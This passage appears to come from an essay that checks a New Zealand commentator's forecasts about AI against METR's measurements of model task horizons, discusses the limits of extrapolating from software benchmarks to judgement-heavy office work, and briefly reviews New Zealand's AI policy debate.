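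A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would, so the horizon is not the time the model spends working. The model also often fails. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length and always failed on another third. On the rest, its results varied between attempts.

Flitter's date follows from the trend as METR first reported it. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will take a little over seven doublings, or 51 months, to reach a working month of about 160 hours. That puts month-long tasks in the middle of 2029.

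Progress has since been faster. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, appeared on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, the update put the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

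At Flitter's seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have been about one working day by then, so his forecast was too slow for the kind of software tasks METR uses. If the faster rate continues, two more doublings will take the horizon from a week to about a month by the middle of 2027.

The exact horizons are uncertain. Before the November update added longer tasks, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current rate of doubling, however, an error of that size would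 move the date when the horizon reaches month-long tasks by only about four months.

The bigger weakness in Flitter's version is that it generalizes from software tasks to AI's abilities overall. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. They are closer to a job for a new contractor than to the work of someone who has known the company and its customers for years.

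Models do considerably worse on less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised results from METR's November update, which included tasks that depend on judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. On the design tasks, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

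In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, he found the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison is a better guide to office work than METR's chart, though it depends on converting scores from one index to another. Even if a model can complete a month-long software task, a New Zealand company should not expect to hand AI a month of ordinary work in 2027.

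These results partly support Flitter's main message, since people are still better at judgement. They also show a problem with how he divides up work. A software task that takes a skilled professional a week is not usually dull, and models can now complete many such tasks. Those tasks all have results that someone can check. A company following his advice would do well to ask, for each task on its list, how anyone would know if the AI had got it wrong.

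### Policy

Flitter says much less about government than about business. He has called on politicians to discuss the economic effects of AI. That is reasonable given his belief that firms are already laying people off, since an employer can train its remaining staff but has little reason to plan for those it has let go. He also discussed on the NZ Tech Podcast how New Zealand could make the most of AI in 2024, including its potential to lead in AI innovation and the role of education.

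The government's approach suits a business like his. MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* describes a "light-touch" policy, based on principles and existing law, and treats uncertainty about regulation as a deterrent to companies using AI. In September, however, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that researchers in computing and law wanted a national AI office or institute and clearer regulation. They were concerned about deepfakes, discrimination and public trust, and thought a global agreement to restrain AI would be hard to secure.

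Flitter has made no known public statement on AI regulation, AI safety or catastrophic risk. In an article on his Fiji talk, Pacific Environments asked whether AI might work with robots against humanity, but the reply it quoted from him was about AI's potential and its mistakes.
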